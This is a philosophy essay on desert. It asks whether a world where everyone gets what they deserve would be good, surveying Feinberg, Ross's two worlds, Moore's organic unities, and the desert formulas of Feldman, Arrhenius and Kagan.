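# Would a World Where Everyone Gets What They Deserve Be Good, and Who Could Judge?

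## What it means to deserve something, and what a perfectly just world would be

In moral philosophy, *desert* is what a person deserves, good or bad, because of something about that person. People often say that a hard worker deserves a raise, that a thief deserves prison, or that a child with cancer did nothing to deserve it. In *Sir John Stuffgut's soup and a taste for desert* (2021), Adam Oliver describes this concern as deeply rooted in human psychology, though he expects people in different places and periods to disagree about how much reward or punishment an act deserves.

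Many people take the concern to its limit and wish that everyone got exactly what they deserved. Such a world would be perfectly just, at least with respect to desert. Would it be good? Who could judge what each person deserves? And does "deserved" mean anything beyond what a society has decided to reward or punish?

The qualification "so far as desert goes" matters because philosophers disagree about how much of justice is a matter of desert. John Stuart Mill, the English utilitarian, wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that "the general mind" conceives of justice most clearly as each person getting the good or evil he deserves. Mill was reporting common opinion, and his own theory bases justice on general utility. The libertarian philosopher John Hospers accepted the common opinion: "Justice is getting what one deserves; what could be simpler?" Joel Feinberg, whose essay "Justice and Personal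 Desert" (1963) shaped most later work on the subject, replied that desert is only one part of justice and perhaps not the most important, according to Grant Babcock's essay on his influence.

Wishing for a perfectly just world is also different from believing that we already live in one, and neither implies the other. Someone who has watched honest people die poor can still think it would be better if they had prospered, and someone convinced that fortune follows virtue can still ask whether that is good. David Miller, in *In Defence of Desert* (2021), points out that the belief can distort people's judgment, leading them to infer without enough evidence that someone who received a larger reward must have performed better. Psychologists study the belief, but whether the world it describes would be good is an ethical question.

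### The parts of a desert claim

A student who has done excellent work in a course deserves a high grade from her teacher. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* expresses the core of any such claim as "S deserves M in virtue of B". Here S is the student, M is the grade, and B is the quality of her work, which philosophers call the *desert base*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, Fred Feldman and Bradford Skow add the *distributor*, the person or institution from whom she deserves the grade, in this case the teacher.

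People can deserve many things that nobody has the job of providing. Those who have worked hard all their lives may deserve some good luck, for example, but this may not call for anyone to do anything. So a person can deserve something, and perhaps it would be good if she had it, even if there is no one who ought to give it to her. Even when someone does have the job of providing what people deserve, desert does not settle what to do. Feinberg holds that a person's deserving something is always a reason to give it to him, but that other reasons can outweigh it.

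Desert also differs from *entitlement*, which comes from the rules of an existing institution. Feldman and Skow illustrate the difference with a will. A wealthy grandfather leaves everything to his rich, vicious grandson, who never showed him any respect, and nothing to his other grandchild, who is poor and virtuous and always cared for him. The law entitles the grandson to the whole fortune, although he does not deserve it and the other grandchild may well deserve a share.

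Feinberg made a similar distinction between desert and entitlement in elections. A candidate for the American presidency deserves to win by being intelligent, honest and fair-minded and by having a program that is good for the country, but a majority of the electoral votes entitles a candidate to the office whether or not he has any of those qualities. When desert and entitlement conflict, Feinberg usually let entitlement prevail. He thought, for example, that the runner who finishes first should get the trophy even if a faster rival had to stop because of an injury. Some philosophers would narrow the gap between the two by holding that the rules of institutions, actual or ideal, determine what people deserve.

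### Rival bases

People who agree that someone deserves something often disagree about why, and this affects what they think the person deserves. The main reasons given are virtue, effort, contribution and harm suffered.

Suppose a furniture workshop, owned by its workers, shares out a yearly bonus. The average member works 40 hours a week, makes 80 chairs a year and receives $800. Nadia has unusually quick hands, so she makes 100 chairs a year working 30 hours a week. She also lies to her colleagues and neglects her sick father. In the spring, a saw that the workshop had failed to repair cut her hand, which cost her $500 in treatment and lost pay.

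If contribution is the base, Nadia deserves $1,000, a quarter more than the average member. If effort is the base, and hours are a fair measure of it, she deserves $600. Her injury gives her a claim to $500 regardless of her output or effort. If virtue is the base, she deserves less than her colleagues, but it is hard to say less of what, since honesty and kindness do not obviously earn a share of the chair money. Those who treat virtue as a desert base usually say that virtuous people deserve happiness.

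Part of the conflict disappears once each base is matched to its own kind of desert. Feinberg thought that the bases vary with the treatment in question, so virtue might call for happiness and injury for compensation without contradiction. Effort and contribution are harder to separate because either could be the basis for deserving the same bonus. Mill discussed almost exactly this case. One side argues that whoever does his best deserves as much as anyone, and that the talented already enjoy admiration and influence without extra pay. The other argues that the more efficient worker has given more, and that a larger part of the joint product is really his work. Mill thought neither argument could be answered on its own terms and concluded that only social utility could decide between them.

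Later philosophers have done little to prove him wrong. Miller imagines an agile person and a clumsy person who try equally hard to rescue a cat from a tree. Only the agile one succeeds. His colleague Jerry Cohen was adamant that the owner should thank both equally, but Miller disagreed. Louis Pojman, in *Justice As Desert* (2001), tries to separate desert, which is based on effort and intention, from what he calls merit, which is based on results and talents. If two workers each produce 100 more widgets than the average, one with ease and the other by straining, they merit the same bonus but the second deserves it more. The distinction is useful, but a workshop with one pot of money must still decide whether to divide it by merit or by desert.

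Who could judge what people deserve also depends on what desert is based on. Pojman remarks that God, who knows people's motives, could reward effort and intention directly, while fallible humans tend to reward results because they can see them. Miller likewise observes that institutions mostly track what people achieve. A human attempt at a perfectly just world would therefore tend to reward contribution, even if desert were truly based on effort or virtue.

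### Must people be responsible for what makes them deserving?

Some philosophers, including the American political philosopher John Rawls, have held that a person can deserve something on a given basis only if he or she is responsible for having that basis. This *responsibility principle* fits the examples of the student and the thief. It also applies to an innocent man whose punishment would deter a wave of crime. Hardly anyone would say that this deterrent effect makes him deserve punishment, and the principle explains this by the fact that he is not responsible for it.

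In 1995, Feldman gave a counterexample to the view that people must be responsible for whatever makes them deserve something. A restaurant serves spoiled food and its customers fall ill. They deserve compensation because the restaurant's negligence harmed them, though they are not responsible for the negligence or the harm. Owen McLeod, in *On being deserving* (1995), cites an earlier and more general remark by John Kleinig that people who deserve compensation are not responsible for what makes them deserve it.

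The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies from defenders of the principle. One is that someone is responsible, namely the restaurant. This supports only a weaker rule, and it does not help with a tornado victim, whom no one has wronged. Saul Smilansky instead proposes a negative connection, in which a person who falls below some baseline of welfare can deserve help partly because she is not responsible for the fall. Others say that justice requires compensating the customers, but that they do not, strictly speaking, deserve it. This last reply keeps the principle true by narrowing the meaning of "deserve", yet "the victims deserve compensation" is a very ordinary desert claim. It seems safer to say that the principle may hold for reward and punishment but fails for compensation.

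Even in that narrower form, it is difficult to say how far back responsibility has to go. Rawls argued that the willingness to make an effort itself depends on fortunate family and social circumstances. If people must be responsible for the causes of their efforts as well as the efforts themselves, it is hard to see how anyone deserves anything. Miller answers that Usain Bolt deserved a gold medal for running 100 meters in 9.69 seconds because he drove his own legs and meant to win, and we need not ask how much he owed to his genes. Miller adds that it is not the job of human beings to dispense divine justice. This answer works for medals, but less well for a world that gives each person exactly the happiness his or her character deserves. Such a world would be dispensing something like divine justice, so the sources of a person's character would seem to matter.

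### Attitudes first, treatment second

Feinberg also thought that the basic things people deserve are *responsive attitudes*, such as gratitude, approval, resentment and blame, which others have toward them because of what they are or did. In his view, people deserve grades, prizes and punishments only because these are fitting ways to express attitudes they already deserve. For example, a researcher who has perfected a serum against a disease deserves gratitude, and an award is one way of showing it. A weak paper deserves disapproval, which an F conveys.

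Feinberg's view bears on whether societies set the standard of desert. If he is right, custom could decide how a community expresses gratitude, by a medal in one place and a pension in another, without deciding who deserves gratitude. His view also weakens the link between wrongdoing and suffering, because if a wrongdoer fundamentally deserves blame, someone has to show separately that pain is the fitting way to express it.

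But the attitudes need some standard. Feldman and Skow describe a terrorist leader who admires a follower for bombing a school. His admiration does not make the bomber deserve admiration, even if the whole community shares it. Only fitting attitudes can count, but calling an attitude fitting comes close to saying that its object deserves it. Feinberg appealed to the attitudes that reasonable people naturally have, but reasonable people do not all respond alike. His view describes the order in which deserts depend on one another better than it explains where they come from.

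### Four perfectly just worlds

"Everyone gets what they deserve" can describe very different worlds, depending on which goods count, what makes people deserve them, and who hands them out. Feldman and Skow distinguish four versions.

Feldman and Skow call the broadest version Universal Desertism. Under it, everyone receives everything they deserve on any basis, including every grade, wage, apology, thank-you note and sporting victory, and the right amount of love, contempt and luck. They describe this as "a veritable wonderland of requited desert" and doubt that political philosophers have anything so fantastic in mind. Such a world may not be possible. As they note elsewhere in the entry, two people can deserve the same thing when only one can have it, and if two runners both deserve to win the same race, they can't both get what they deserve unless they tie.

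Under Divine Moral Desertism, happiness is the only good that people deserve, moral virtue or vice is the only basis for desert, and God matches one to the other after death. Feldman and Skow take the idea from the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. His *The Ultimate Origin of Things* (1697) contains a "law of justice" under which each person is to be happy "in proportion to his own virtue" and to whatever his will has added to the good of all. Because the second clause concerns the will, a person whose good intentions came to nothing would presumably lose little happiness as a result.

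Leibniz believed that the actual universe obeys this law. He knew the objection that the worst often happens to the best people, and answered that humans have seen only a few thousand years of an eternity. They are like people who see one small corner of a covered painting and find a jumble of colors. The analogy shows at most that apparent injustice is compatible with a just whole. Leibniz based his positive case on an argument from God's perfection.

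Earthly Moral Desertism also holds that happiness should match virtue, but it makes the state responsible for achieving this within each citizen's lifetime. Rawls attacked something like this view, and some of his objections concern the difficulties a government would face in trying to carry it out. Mill had already raised another obstacle. He thought people would gladly see the law enforce justice in the smallest details of life if they were not rightly afraid of trusting a magistrate with so much power over individuals.

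The most modest version, Political Economic Desertism, covers only what a state owes its citizens, such as voting rights, police protection and tax refunds. The bases for deserving these things are equally limited, such as being a citizen or having suffered unjustified harm from a government agency. A government could fully meet this standard without considering whether its citizens were good or happy, and its country might then do very badly by the standard of Earthly Moral Desertism. T. M. Scanlon objects that desert cannot be what justifies a system of unequal benefits. Feldman and Skow suggest in reply that citizens might deserve to live under such a system because they need it to flourish.

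Most of the debate over whether a perfectly just world would be good is about a world in which happiness matches virtue, whether God, a government or an impersonal law of nature does the matching. Philosophers call this kind of desert *moral desert*, and many think it is the only kind that affects how good a world is. Suppose a neighbor accidentally tears up some of your plants, but you care nothing for the plants or for him. You deserve an apology, but getting one wouldn't make your life better, and on this view it wouldn't make the world better either. A virtuous person's misery, on the same view, does make the world worse, because she has less welfare than she deserves.

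## Ross's two worlds: is it better when happiness follows virtue?

When a virtuous person is miserable, it is hard to tell whether desert makes the situation worse, because misery is bad whoever suffers it. To find out, we need to compare two situations with the same amount of misery. The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) made such a comparison in *The Right and the Good* (1930).

Ross imagined two states of the universe with the same total amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are all happy and the vicious are miserable; in the other, the reverse is true. He expected almost everyone to judge the first far better. In *The Ethics of Punishment*, an article from the same period, he also wrote that a universe where "people are happy in proportion to their merit" is clearly better than one where the good are miserable and the bad happy.

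We can compare Ross's two states, which we'll call the matched world and the mismatched world, by imagining a universe with only two people. Ann has a good character and Victor has a bad one.

| | Moral character | Welfare in the matched world | Welfare in the mismatched world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| Victor | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| Totals | virtue 10, vice 10 | pleasure 10, pain 10 | pleasure 10, pain 10 |

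The world where happiness matches virtue has no more pleasure, no less pain and no better people than the other, so if we are right to prefer it, the match itself must make it better. Ross therefore included justice, by which he meant happiness in proportion to merit, on his list of things good in themselves, along with virtue, knowledge and pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he regarded virtue, knowledge and pleasure as states of mind, and justice as a relation between virtue and pleasure.

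Ross had a reason to keep the amount of virtue equal in both worlds. He held that no amount of pleasure is worth as much as any amount of virtue, so even slightly more virtue in the matched world would have made him rank that world higher. The source of the happiness matters too. Ross denied that pleasure in cruelty is good, and a reader who pictures Victor enjoying other people's pain may be reacting to the cruelty. The comparison is better if the happy person in each world enjoys good health and good weather.

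Garrath Williams, in *Who are we to judge?*, gives a reason to doubt that such totals make sense. He argues that we usually judge people by particular traits and actions, and that it is hard to see how we could rank everyone on a single moral scale. But Ross's comparison doesn't require totals. If Ann and Victor keep their characters but exchange fortunes, the two worlds contain the same characters and the same fortunes, however we measure character and welfare. We only have to agree that Ann is a better person than Victor, and Williams accepts that we can make some overall judgments of people.

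### How a match could have value

Many philosophers calculate the value of a world by adding up the values of the good and bad things in it. In *Rossian Totalism About Intrinsic Value*, Oliveira (2016) attributes a precise version of this rule to Fred Feldman. If the rule is right, and if only virtue, vice, pleasure and pain have value, the two worlds must be equally good.

The English philosopher G. E. Moore had already rejected simple addition in *Principia Ethica* (1903). His principle of *organic unities* is that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. For example, he thought that a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and mere awareness has little value either, but awareness of a beautiful object is worth much more than the two added together. Oliveira adds an example from Noah Lemos, in which Jones is displeased that Smith is suffering.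 Displeasure and suffering are both bad, yet Lemos judges it good that Jones is displeased about Smith's suffering. Moore likewise held in *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his book, that some wholes containing something evil are great goods, such as courage and compassion.

Moore applied the principle to punishment. Ross reports that Moore thought crime and pain are both bad, but a crime together with the criminal's pain might be less bad than the crime alone, and might even be good. Thomas Hurka, in *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (2014), extends the idea to moral desert in general. If a virtuous person is happy, her virtue and her pleasure are each good, and their occurring in the same life is a further good, which Hurka calls a *desert-good*. A vicious person's pain is also part of a desert-good. When a virtuous person suffers or a vicious one enjoys himself, the combination is a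 *desert-evil*. The matched world in the table therefore has two desert-goods, and the mismatched world has two desert-evils.

People who think the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts can keep that rule by counting each match between virtue and happiness as another item in the sum, and Ross's list of goods supports this approach. Either way, Moore's principle shows only that a match could have value, and Ross relies on our judgment about the two worlds to show that it does.

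Hurka's principle concerns combinations within a single life, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Ross came to think of justice as what he called a situational good, which consists in relations between individuals. In *Moral Goodness*, a chapter of his later book *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), he also distinguished things worthy of admiration from things it is right to take satisfaction in. He put justice in the second group, along with other people's pleasure. On this view it is right to be glad of the matched world, though it is not admirable in the way Ann is.

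We can also explain the preference for the matched world without any extra good. Ross held that pleasure is good unless something about the situation prevents it from being good, and he thought that being undeserved can do this. Victor's 10 units of pleasure in the mismatched world would then count for nothing, so nothing would offset Ann's pain. That makes the mismatched world worse by 10 units, even if Victor's pain in the matched world is as bad as anyone else's.

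Ross's comparison changes two things at once, Ann's fortune and Victor's, and either could explain a preference for the matched world. So a person can prefer that world without believing that anyone deserves to suffer. Ross himself had "no clear conviction" that vice punished is in itself better than vice unpunished.

### The hedonist's denial

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. They have to call the two worlds equally good, since moving from the mismatched world to the matched one gives Ann 20 more units of welfare and Victor 20 fewer.

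Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, separates two assumptions behind the utilitarian view that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure: that we ought to produce as much good as possible, and that only pleasure is good. The two worlds challenge only the second. A utilitarian could give it up and still maximize the good, counting the match between virtue and happiness as one of the goods. Moore's theory allows this because he was a utilitarian who recognized many goods.

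Ross spent little time on hedonism because he thought it obvious that pleasure is not the only good. A hedonist can reply that common opinion is mistaken and moral theory should correct it. But Ross regarded the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people as the data of ethics, much as sense perceptions are the data of natural science. He would discard a conviction only if it conflicted with others that held up better on reflection.

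The hedonist's position is weak by that test. Someone can believe that pleasure is good and still prefer the matched world. That preference conflicts only with the further claim that nothing else is good, and few people are as sure of that claim as they are that Ann should be the happy one.

Still, Ross may have overestimated how much people agree about desert. Hanna (2018), in *Hitting Retributivism Where It Hurts*, presents evidence that many people's intuitions conflict with a view common among philosophers. On that view, whenever someone deserves something, it is intrinsically good that she get it, or there is a reason to give it to her apart from any further benefit. This evidence counts against treating the value of desert as common ground, but it does not refute the ranking. People who reject the view because they see nothing good in deserved suffering could still prefer the matched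 world for Ann's sake.

### Are we thinking about incentives?

A sceptic could accept that people prefer the matched world but think they are wrong about why. A real town where honesty leads to ruin and fraud pays well will soon have fewer honest people. When we picture the mismatched world, we may add this decline without noticing. We would then prefer the matched world for its good effects, and the match would have no value of its own.

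Defenders can reply that Ross's description already excludes this. The totals cover the whole universe, so they include any virtue or happiness that incentives produce. Ross also separated such effects from desert when he discussed punishment. He granted that unpunished crime endangers society and the criminal's own character, but he thought that anyone who appeals to those dangers is no longer defending retribution for its own sake.

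However, readers may imagine more than Ross tells them to. A more specific case makes this easier to avoid. Suppose Ann and Victor live on separate islands, neither knows the other exists, and both have made the last moral choice of their lives. One will now have a year of painful illness and the other a year of excellent health, and nobody else will ever find out. No one's behavior can change as a result. If it still seems better for Victor to be the one who is ill, we cannot be relying on incentives in this case, though incentives might explain how we came to think this way.

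### An evolved taste for punishing

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene argues that humans have "a taste for retribution" because punishing wrongdoers helped our ancestors cooperate and so spread their genes. We would have this taste whether or not wrongdoers deserved to suffer. If it explains why we prefer the world where happiness follows virtue, our preference is poor evidence that that world is better.

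In *The Evolution of Retribution*, Isaac Wiegman (2017) uses an experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002 to illustrate how such a taste could work. They put people in anonymous groups of four and gave each person 20 units of money. Every unit a player invested in a common project returned 0.4 units to each member of the group. If three players invested everything and the fourth invested nothing, the fourth finished with 44 units and the others with 24 each. The players knew they would never meet the same person twice. By the sixth round, 58.9% of them invested nothing.

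In another version, players could pay one unit to take three units from someone else in their group. The average investment immediately rose above 12 units, and by the sixth round 38.9% of players were investing everything they had. More than 80% punished someone at least once. They punished just as often in the last round, when no one could benefit later.

The results of the last round suggest that people do not punish only because they calculate future benefits, which weakens the incentive explanation. But the results also fit Greene's idea of an ingrained disposition to punish even when punishing achieves nothing. Wiegman takes only "a pinch of evidence" from the study, mainly to show how anger might have evolved.

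Several philosophers, including Selim Berker and Guy Kahane, have replied to Greene that his kind of argument proves too much. Evolution can also explain why we think pain is bad. If an evolutionary origin discredits the preference for the matched world, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad, which hedonism depends on.

Wiegman tries to avoid this reply with a narrower argument. He describes anger as a reaction to a past wrong that need not involve any idea of a future result, much as a heat-seeking missile can follow a target without containing a picture of it. Anger makes punishing seem valuable apart from its results. But if anger evolved because it secured cooperation, we have this feeling because of the results of punishing, which makes it poor evidence that acts of punishment have value of their own. In later work, Wiegman extends the argument to challenge the claim that punishment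 is right in itself.

This is more persuasive than Greene's version, but nobody punishes anyone in Ross's two worlds. Preferring the matched world is a judgment about an outcome, and Wiegman wants to leave such judgments intact. Anger at a flourishing Victor could still influence the judgment, but it does not explain why we mind Ann's misery more than his. Ross's own case also suggests that a taste for punishing is not the whole explanation. He thought most thoughtful people had lost any sense of a duty to punish for its own sake, and he felt none himself, but he still found the matched world clearly better.

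An evolutionary explanation of beliefs about desert would be more relevant to Ross's comparison than one of punishment. Gibson (2026) offers one, arguing that hominin evolution explains why people connect desert and blame so closely with intention. Gibson also remarks that surprisingly little work exists on how judgments of moral responsibility evolved. Ross could not have dismissed such research without considering it, since he allowed that some of our strongest moral repulsions might be "relics of a bygone system of totems and fetishes". He would have asked whether the conviction survives reflection once we know its history. The thought that Ann should be spared the illness probably survives better than the thought that Victor should have it.

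### A world where everyone is happy

Even if the matched world is better, that does not mean anyone should try to create it through punishment. Ross warned that such an attempt would have to consider a person's whole character, whereas the law punishes someone for breaking a particular rule. The offender may be "more sinned against than sinning" and may have had a harder life than many people who broke no law. Punishing him could then make the match between suffering and guilt worse.

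Ross's two worlds are also extremes. Someone can prefer the world where happiness matches virtue to its complete reversal without thinking that the exact proportion a perfectly just world would require is better than a rough one.

Both worlds also contain misery. In a third world, Ann and Victor each have 10 units of pleasure. Nobody suffers and there is twice as much pleasure as in the matched world, but Victor is much happier than he deserves. People who care a great deal about desert may think this world worse than the matched one, while others will think it better. Both groups can agree with Ross that the mismatched world is the worst of the three. His comparison keeps the amount of pleasure fixed, so it cannot show how much pleasure matching happiness to virtue is worth.

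## Putting numbers on desert: a good person and a bad one

To work out how much pleasure a better match between happiness and virtue is worth, we need a theory that gives every possible world a value based on how well each person's life goes and how well that person deserves it to go.

Fred Feldman proposed a way to put numbers on desert in 1995, in reply to John Rawls's objection to utilitarianism. Traditional utilitarians add up everyone's welfare and ignore who gets it. Suppose Smith and Jones each deserve 25 units of welfare. A traditional utilitarian must say that a world where each gets 25 is no better than one where Smith gets 50 and Jones gets nothing. Feldman kept the rule that the right act is the one with the best outcome, but adjusted the value of each person's welfare according to what that person deserves.

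### Multiplying and subtracting

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feldman and Bradford Skow describe two simple formulas for making the adjustment. One multiplies the welfare each person gets by the welfare they deserve, then adds up the results. Suppose Smith deserves 10 units, Jones deserves 20, and both have nothing. Giving 10 units to Smith produces a value of 100, while giving them to Jones produces 200. It seems right that Jones should come first, because he is more deserving.

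The other formula takes each person's welfare and subtracts the distance between what the person gets and what he deserves. Someone who deserves 20 and gets 100 is 80 units away from what he deserves, so his life adds 100 − 80 = 20 to the value of the world.

The formulas disagree when someone already has more than he deserves. Suppose Jones has 100 units, Smith has none, and we can give another 10 to one of them.

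| | Smith's welfare (deserves 10) | Jones's welfare (deserves 20) | Welfare × desert | Welfare − distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help nobody | 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Help Smith | 10 | 100 | 2,100 | 30 |
| Help Jones | 0 | 110 | 2,200 | 10 |

Multiplication favors giving the 10 units to Jones, because each of his units counts for 20 however many he has, while subtraction favors giving them to Smith. The multiplication result is hard to accept because Jones already has five times what he deserves, and the same 10 units would give Smith exactly what he deserves.

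Multiplying what people deserve by what they get works even worse for bad people. If someone deserves −10 and gets −10, the formula gives his life a value of +100. If he gets −1,000, the value rises to +10,000. Shelly Kagan (2005) makes this objection to a similar view in his lecture *The Geometry of Desert*. He imagines Dorian, a man wicked enough to deserve some suffering. If every unit of Dorian's welfare makes the world 0.3 units worse, then the world keeps getting better the more he suffers, without limit. Kagan thinks even people who believe in deserved suffering should reject this, because at some point Dorian is suffering enough.

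Ingmar Persson pointed out in 1997 that Feldman himself used both ideas without separating them. Persson's "merit idea" is that a more deserving person's pleasure is worth more, and his "fit idea" is that what matters is how closely people's pleasure matches their desert. Gustaf Arrhenius, in *Desert as Fit* (2006), shows how the two conflict. One of Feldman's principles is that positive desert makes pleasure more valuable. By that principle alone, one unit of pleasure should be worth a great deal if it goes to someone who deserves 100. But Feldman also held that if this person receives only that one unit, the life has a value of −49.

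### How much should desert count?

The subtraction formula treats a unit of mismatch as exactly as bad as a unit of welfare is good, but we could give mismatches more or less weight. If we call the weight *k*, the value of a person's life is:

value = welfare − *k* × (distance from what the person deserves)

An invented example shows how much depends on *k*. A is a good person who deserves 20 units of welfare. B is a bad person who deserves −10, a somewhat miserable life. In one world, both get exactly what they deserve. In another, both are happy, with 20 units each.

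With exact desert there is no mismatch, so the total is 20 − 10 = 10 whatever *k* is. With universal happiness, the two have 40 units of welfare between them, but B is 30 units above what he deserves, so the total is 40 − 30*k*.

| Weight on desert (*k*) | Exact desert (A 20, B −10) | Universal happiness (A 20, B 20) | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 25 | Universal happiness |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Tie |
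| 2 | 10 | −20 | Exact desert |

Once B has what he deserves, each further unit of happiness adds 1 for his welfare and subtracts *k* for the mismatch. If *k* is less than 1, the extra happiness improves the world, however little he deserves it. If *k* is more than 1, the extra happiness makes the world worse. The encyclopedia's formula sets *k* at exactly 1, so the extra happiness makes no difference, which is why giving Jones another 10 units left the total unchanged.

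Someone who prefers Ross's matched world to its reverse only has to accept that *k* is above zero, which does not settle whether exact desert is better than universal happiness.

We can test a weight by looking at what else it implies. At *k* = 2, B's life has a value of −40 whether he is happy at 20 or suffers at −20. Anyone who chooses that weight must therefore say that letting B be happy is as bad as making him suffer twice as much as he deserves. This may lead some people who prefer exact desert to reconsider.

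In a world of a thousand people like B, all at −10, everyone gets exactly what they deserve, so the world is perfectly just. But its total value is −10,000, and no choice of *k* can change that, because there are no mismatches to weigh. An empty world, with a value of zero, would be better. By this formula, perfect justice prevents the loss from mismatches, but it does not make a world good.

The formula gets this result because it counts deserved pain as bad. Arrhenius quotes Thomas Hurka's objection that Feldman's theory makes deserved pain "purely and simply good", so we should feel only pleasure when someone suffers a deserved punishment. Hurka finds it more plausible to be satisfied that justice is being done and also pained by the suffering. A formula that values welfare and desert separately fits both feelings, because it counts the justice as good and the suffering as bad. Arrhenius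 prefers such a formula, though he does not think Hurka's objection refutes Feldman.

### Sharing among equals

Erik Carlson argued in 1997 that any theory of this kind should meet two conditions. If there is just enough welfare for everyone to get what they deserve, the best distribution should give each person what they deserve. And if everyone is equally deserving, equal shares should be best. Carlson showed that Feldman's theory fails both conditions.

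The subtraction formula meets the condition about having just enough but fails the one about equal shares. Suppose two people each deserve 20 units and there are only 20 to share. If each gets 10, each life has a value of 10 − 10 = 0, for a total of 0. If one person gets everything, the values are 20 and −20, which also total 0. The formula therefore rates giving one person everything as no worse than an equal split, which is the kind of indifference that Rawls complained about.

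Carlson offered a formula in which a large shortfall reduces value much more than an equally large surplus increases it. Arrhenius objects that it ignores proportion. If one person deserves 2 units and has 1, and another deserves 100 and has 99, Carlson's formula makes one more unit equally valuable for either of them. Arrhenius thinks the unit should go to the first person, who has only half of what she deserves. The subtraction formula has the same fault, since both people are one unit short.

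Arrhenius's remedy is to make each additional unit worth less as a person gets closer to what she deserves. If someone deserves 10, moving her from 3 to 4 improves the match more than moving her from 4 to 5. Equal shares are therefore best among equally deserving people. If four of them have 10, 8, 6 and 4 units, it would be better for each to have 7. However, his principles only compare matches between people who deserve the same amount. They allow us to put the person who has 1 of the 2 units she deserves first, but do not require it.

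Some philosophers think equality matters only because of results like this one. Malcai and Segev (2024) describe a view on which inequality is bad only if the people involved do not have what they deserve. On the rival view, equality and desert are separate concerns. If a saint is happier than a sinner and each has exactly what he or she deserves, the inequality is not bad on the first view, but someone who values equality for its own sake can still regret it.

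Persson and Peter Vallentyne also criticized Feldman's theory as an account of just distribution, Vallentyne in "Taking Justice Too Seriously" (1995). But choosing a replacement is difficult because many different functions fit the same general ideas about desert. Skow calls this "an embarrassment of riches" in *How to adjust utility for desert* (2011) and defends one of the functions.

### Kagan's mountains

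Kagan leaves welfare aside and asks only how good or bad an outcome is with respect to desert. His book, also called *The Geometry of Desert*, came out in 2012 and contains 203 graphs, according to Thomas Hurka's review, *The Geometry of Desert, by Shelly Kagan* (2014). On each graph, the horizontal axis shows a person's welfare and the vertical axis shows how good that level of welfare is with respect to desert. Each person's line is shaped like a mountain, peaking at the welfare the person deserves and falling on both sides, because having too much departs from desert just as having too little does. More virtuous people have peaks further to the right.

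Retributivists put some peaks below zero because they think sufficiently bad people deserve to suffer. Kagan calls those who deny this "moderates". They can accept the rest of his theory and leave out the mountains with negative peaks.

The sides of the mountains need not be equally steep. Kagan introduces this idea with a factory explosion that injures two workers, Amos and Boris. They are in equal pain, and there is only one dose of painkiller. If neither is to blame, we should flip a coin. If Boris caused the explosion by forgetting to turn off a sparking mechanism, most people would give the dose to Amos. Boris's fault gives Amos priority, even if Boris does not deserve to suffer.

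Kagan applies the same idea to a saint and a sinner. If one of them must get 10 units less than they deserve, it is better for the sinner to fall short, and if one must get 10 units more, it is better for the saint to have the extra. So the saint's mountain is steep on the side where people get too little and gentle on the side where they get too much, while the sinner's is the reverse. The mountains tilt like a swinging bell when they are drawn in a row from the most vicious person to the most virtuous, and Kagan calls this "bell motion".

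Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit below what the saint deserves reduces value by 3 and each unit above reduces it by 1, and that these figures are reversed for the sinner. Leaving the saint 10 units short then lowers value by 30, but leaving the sinner 10 short lowers it by only 10. If the mountains tilt in this way, universal happiness is much worse in terms of desert when some of the happy people are wicked than when everyone is fairly good and merely better off than they deserve.

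The tilt also has a consequence that Hurka finds doubtful. If B deserves −10, leaving him at 0 reduces value by 30 on these numbers, while making him suffer at −20 reduces it by only 10. So punishing him too little is worse than punishing him too much by the same amount. Hurka thinks many people would say the opposite, that excessive punishment is the greater injustice even when the offender is bad. Kagan could reply that they are reacting to the suffering itself, which he deliberately leaves out of his graphs. The simple subtraction formula fits this reply, since it counts the two errors as equal mismatches and ranks the excessive punishment lower only because B has less welfare. Still, Hurka expects many people to insist that their judgment is about justice, and not only about pain.

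Saul Smilansky, in his review of *The Geometry of Desert* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, questions the mountain shape. He sees why there should be a limit to how much a bad person suffers, but he doubts that morality should object to a very good person becoming happier and happier. He suspects that Kagan treats the two cases alike because he likes symmetrical graphs. Kagan mentions that the line might level off beyond the peak for sufficiently virtuous people, but he sets this possibility aside. If it does, exactly what they deserve is only a minimum for them, and a world that gave them more would be no worse.

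Smilansky also discusses people who took part in the Holocaust and received very lenient sentences from West German courts. Even a token sentence brings such a person closer to what he deserves, so it is an improvement on Kagan's graph. Smilansky thinks it may be a "mockery of desert" and worse than no punishment, partly because a light sentence can make it easier for the person to live with himself. The graph can account for that effect, since a sentence that leaves him better off overall moves him further from his peak. But a graph of one man's welfare seems less able to show what is wrong with pretending to have done justice.

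### What does the height of a mountain measure?

Kagan also asks how high the peaks should be. Getting what you deserve might have no positive value and merely avoid something bad. All the peaks would then have a height of zero, which Kagan compares to underwater mountains whose tops just reach the surface. It might instead be a positive good, equally great for everyone. Or it might matter more for people who deserve a great deal of happiness or suffering, so that their peaks are higher. Kagan does not choose between these views in his lecture.

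The choice affects the value of the world of a thousand wrongdoers. The subtraction formula gives no bonus for a perfect match, so it fits the view that the peaks have a height of zero. If each perfect match were instead worth 15 units, each life would have a value of −10 + 15 = 5. The total would be 5,000, so a world containing nothing but deserved misery would be better than an empty one. People who find that unacceptable have a reason to make the bonus small or drop it.

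Skow has questioned what the height of the mountains measures. In the encyclopedia, he and Feldman compare someone who deserves 50 units and gets 50 with someone who deserves 200 and gets 200. If "from the perspective of desert" means considering only how close people are to what they deserve, the two cases are obviously equally good. The second contains more welfare, but that makes it better overall, not better with respect to desert. Yet Kagan treats whether the cases are equally good as an open question, so he must mean something else by the phrase. Skow discusses the question further in *Kagan, Shelly. The Geometry of Desert* (2014).

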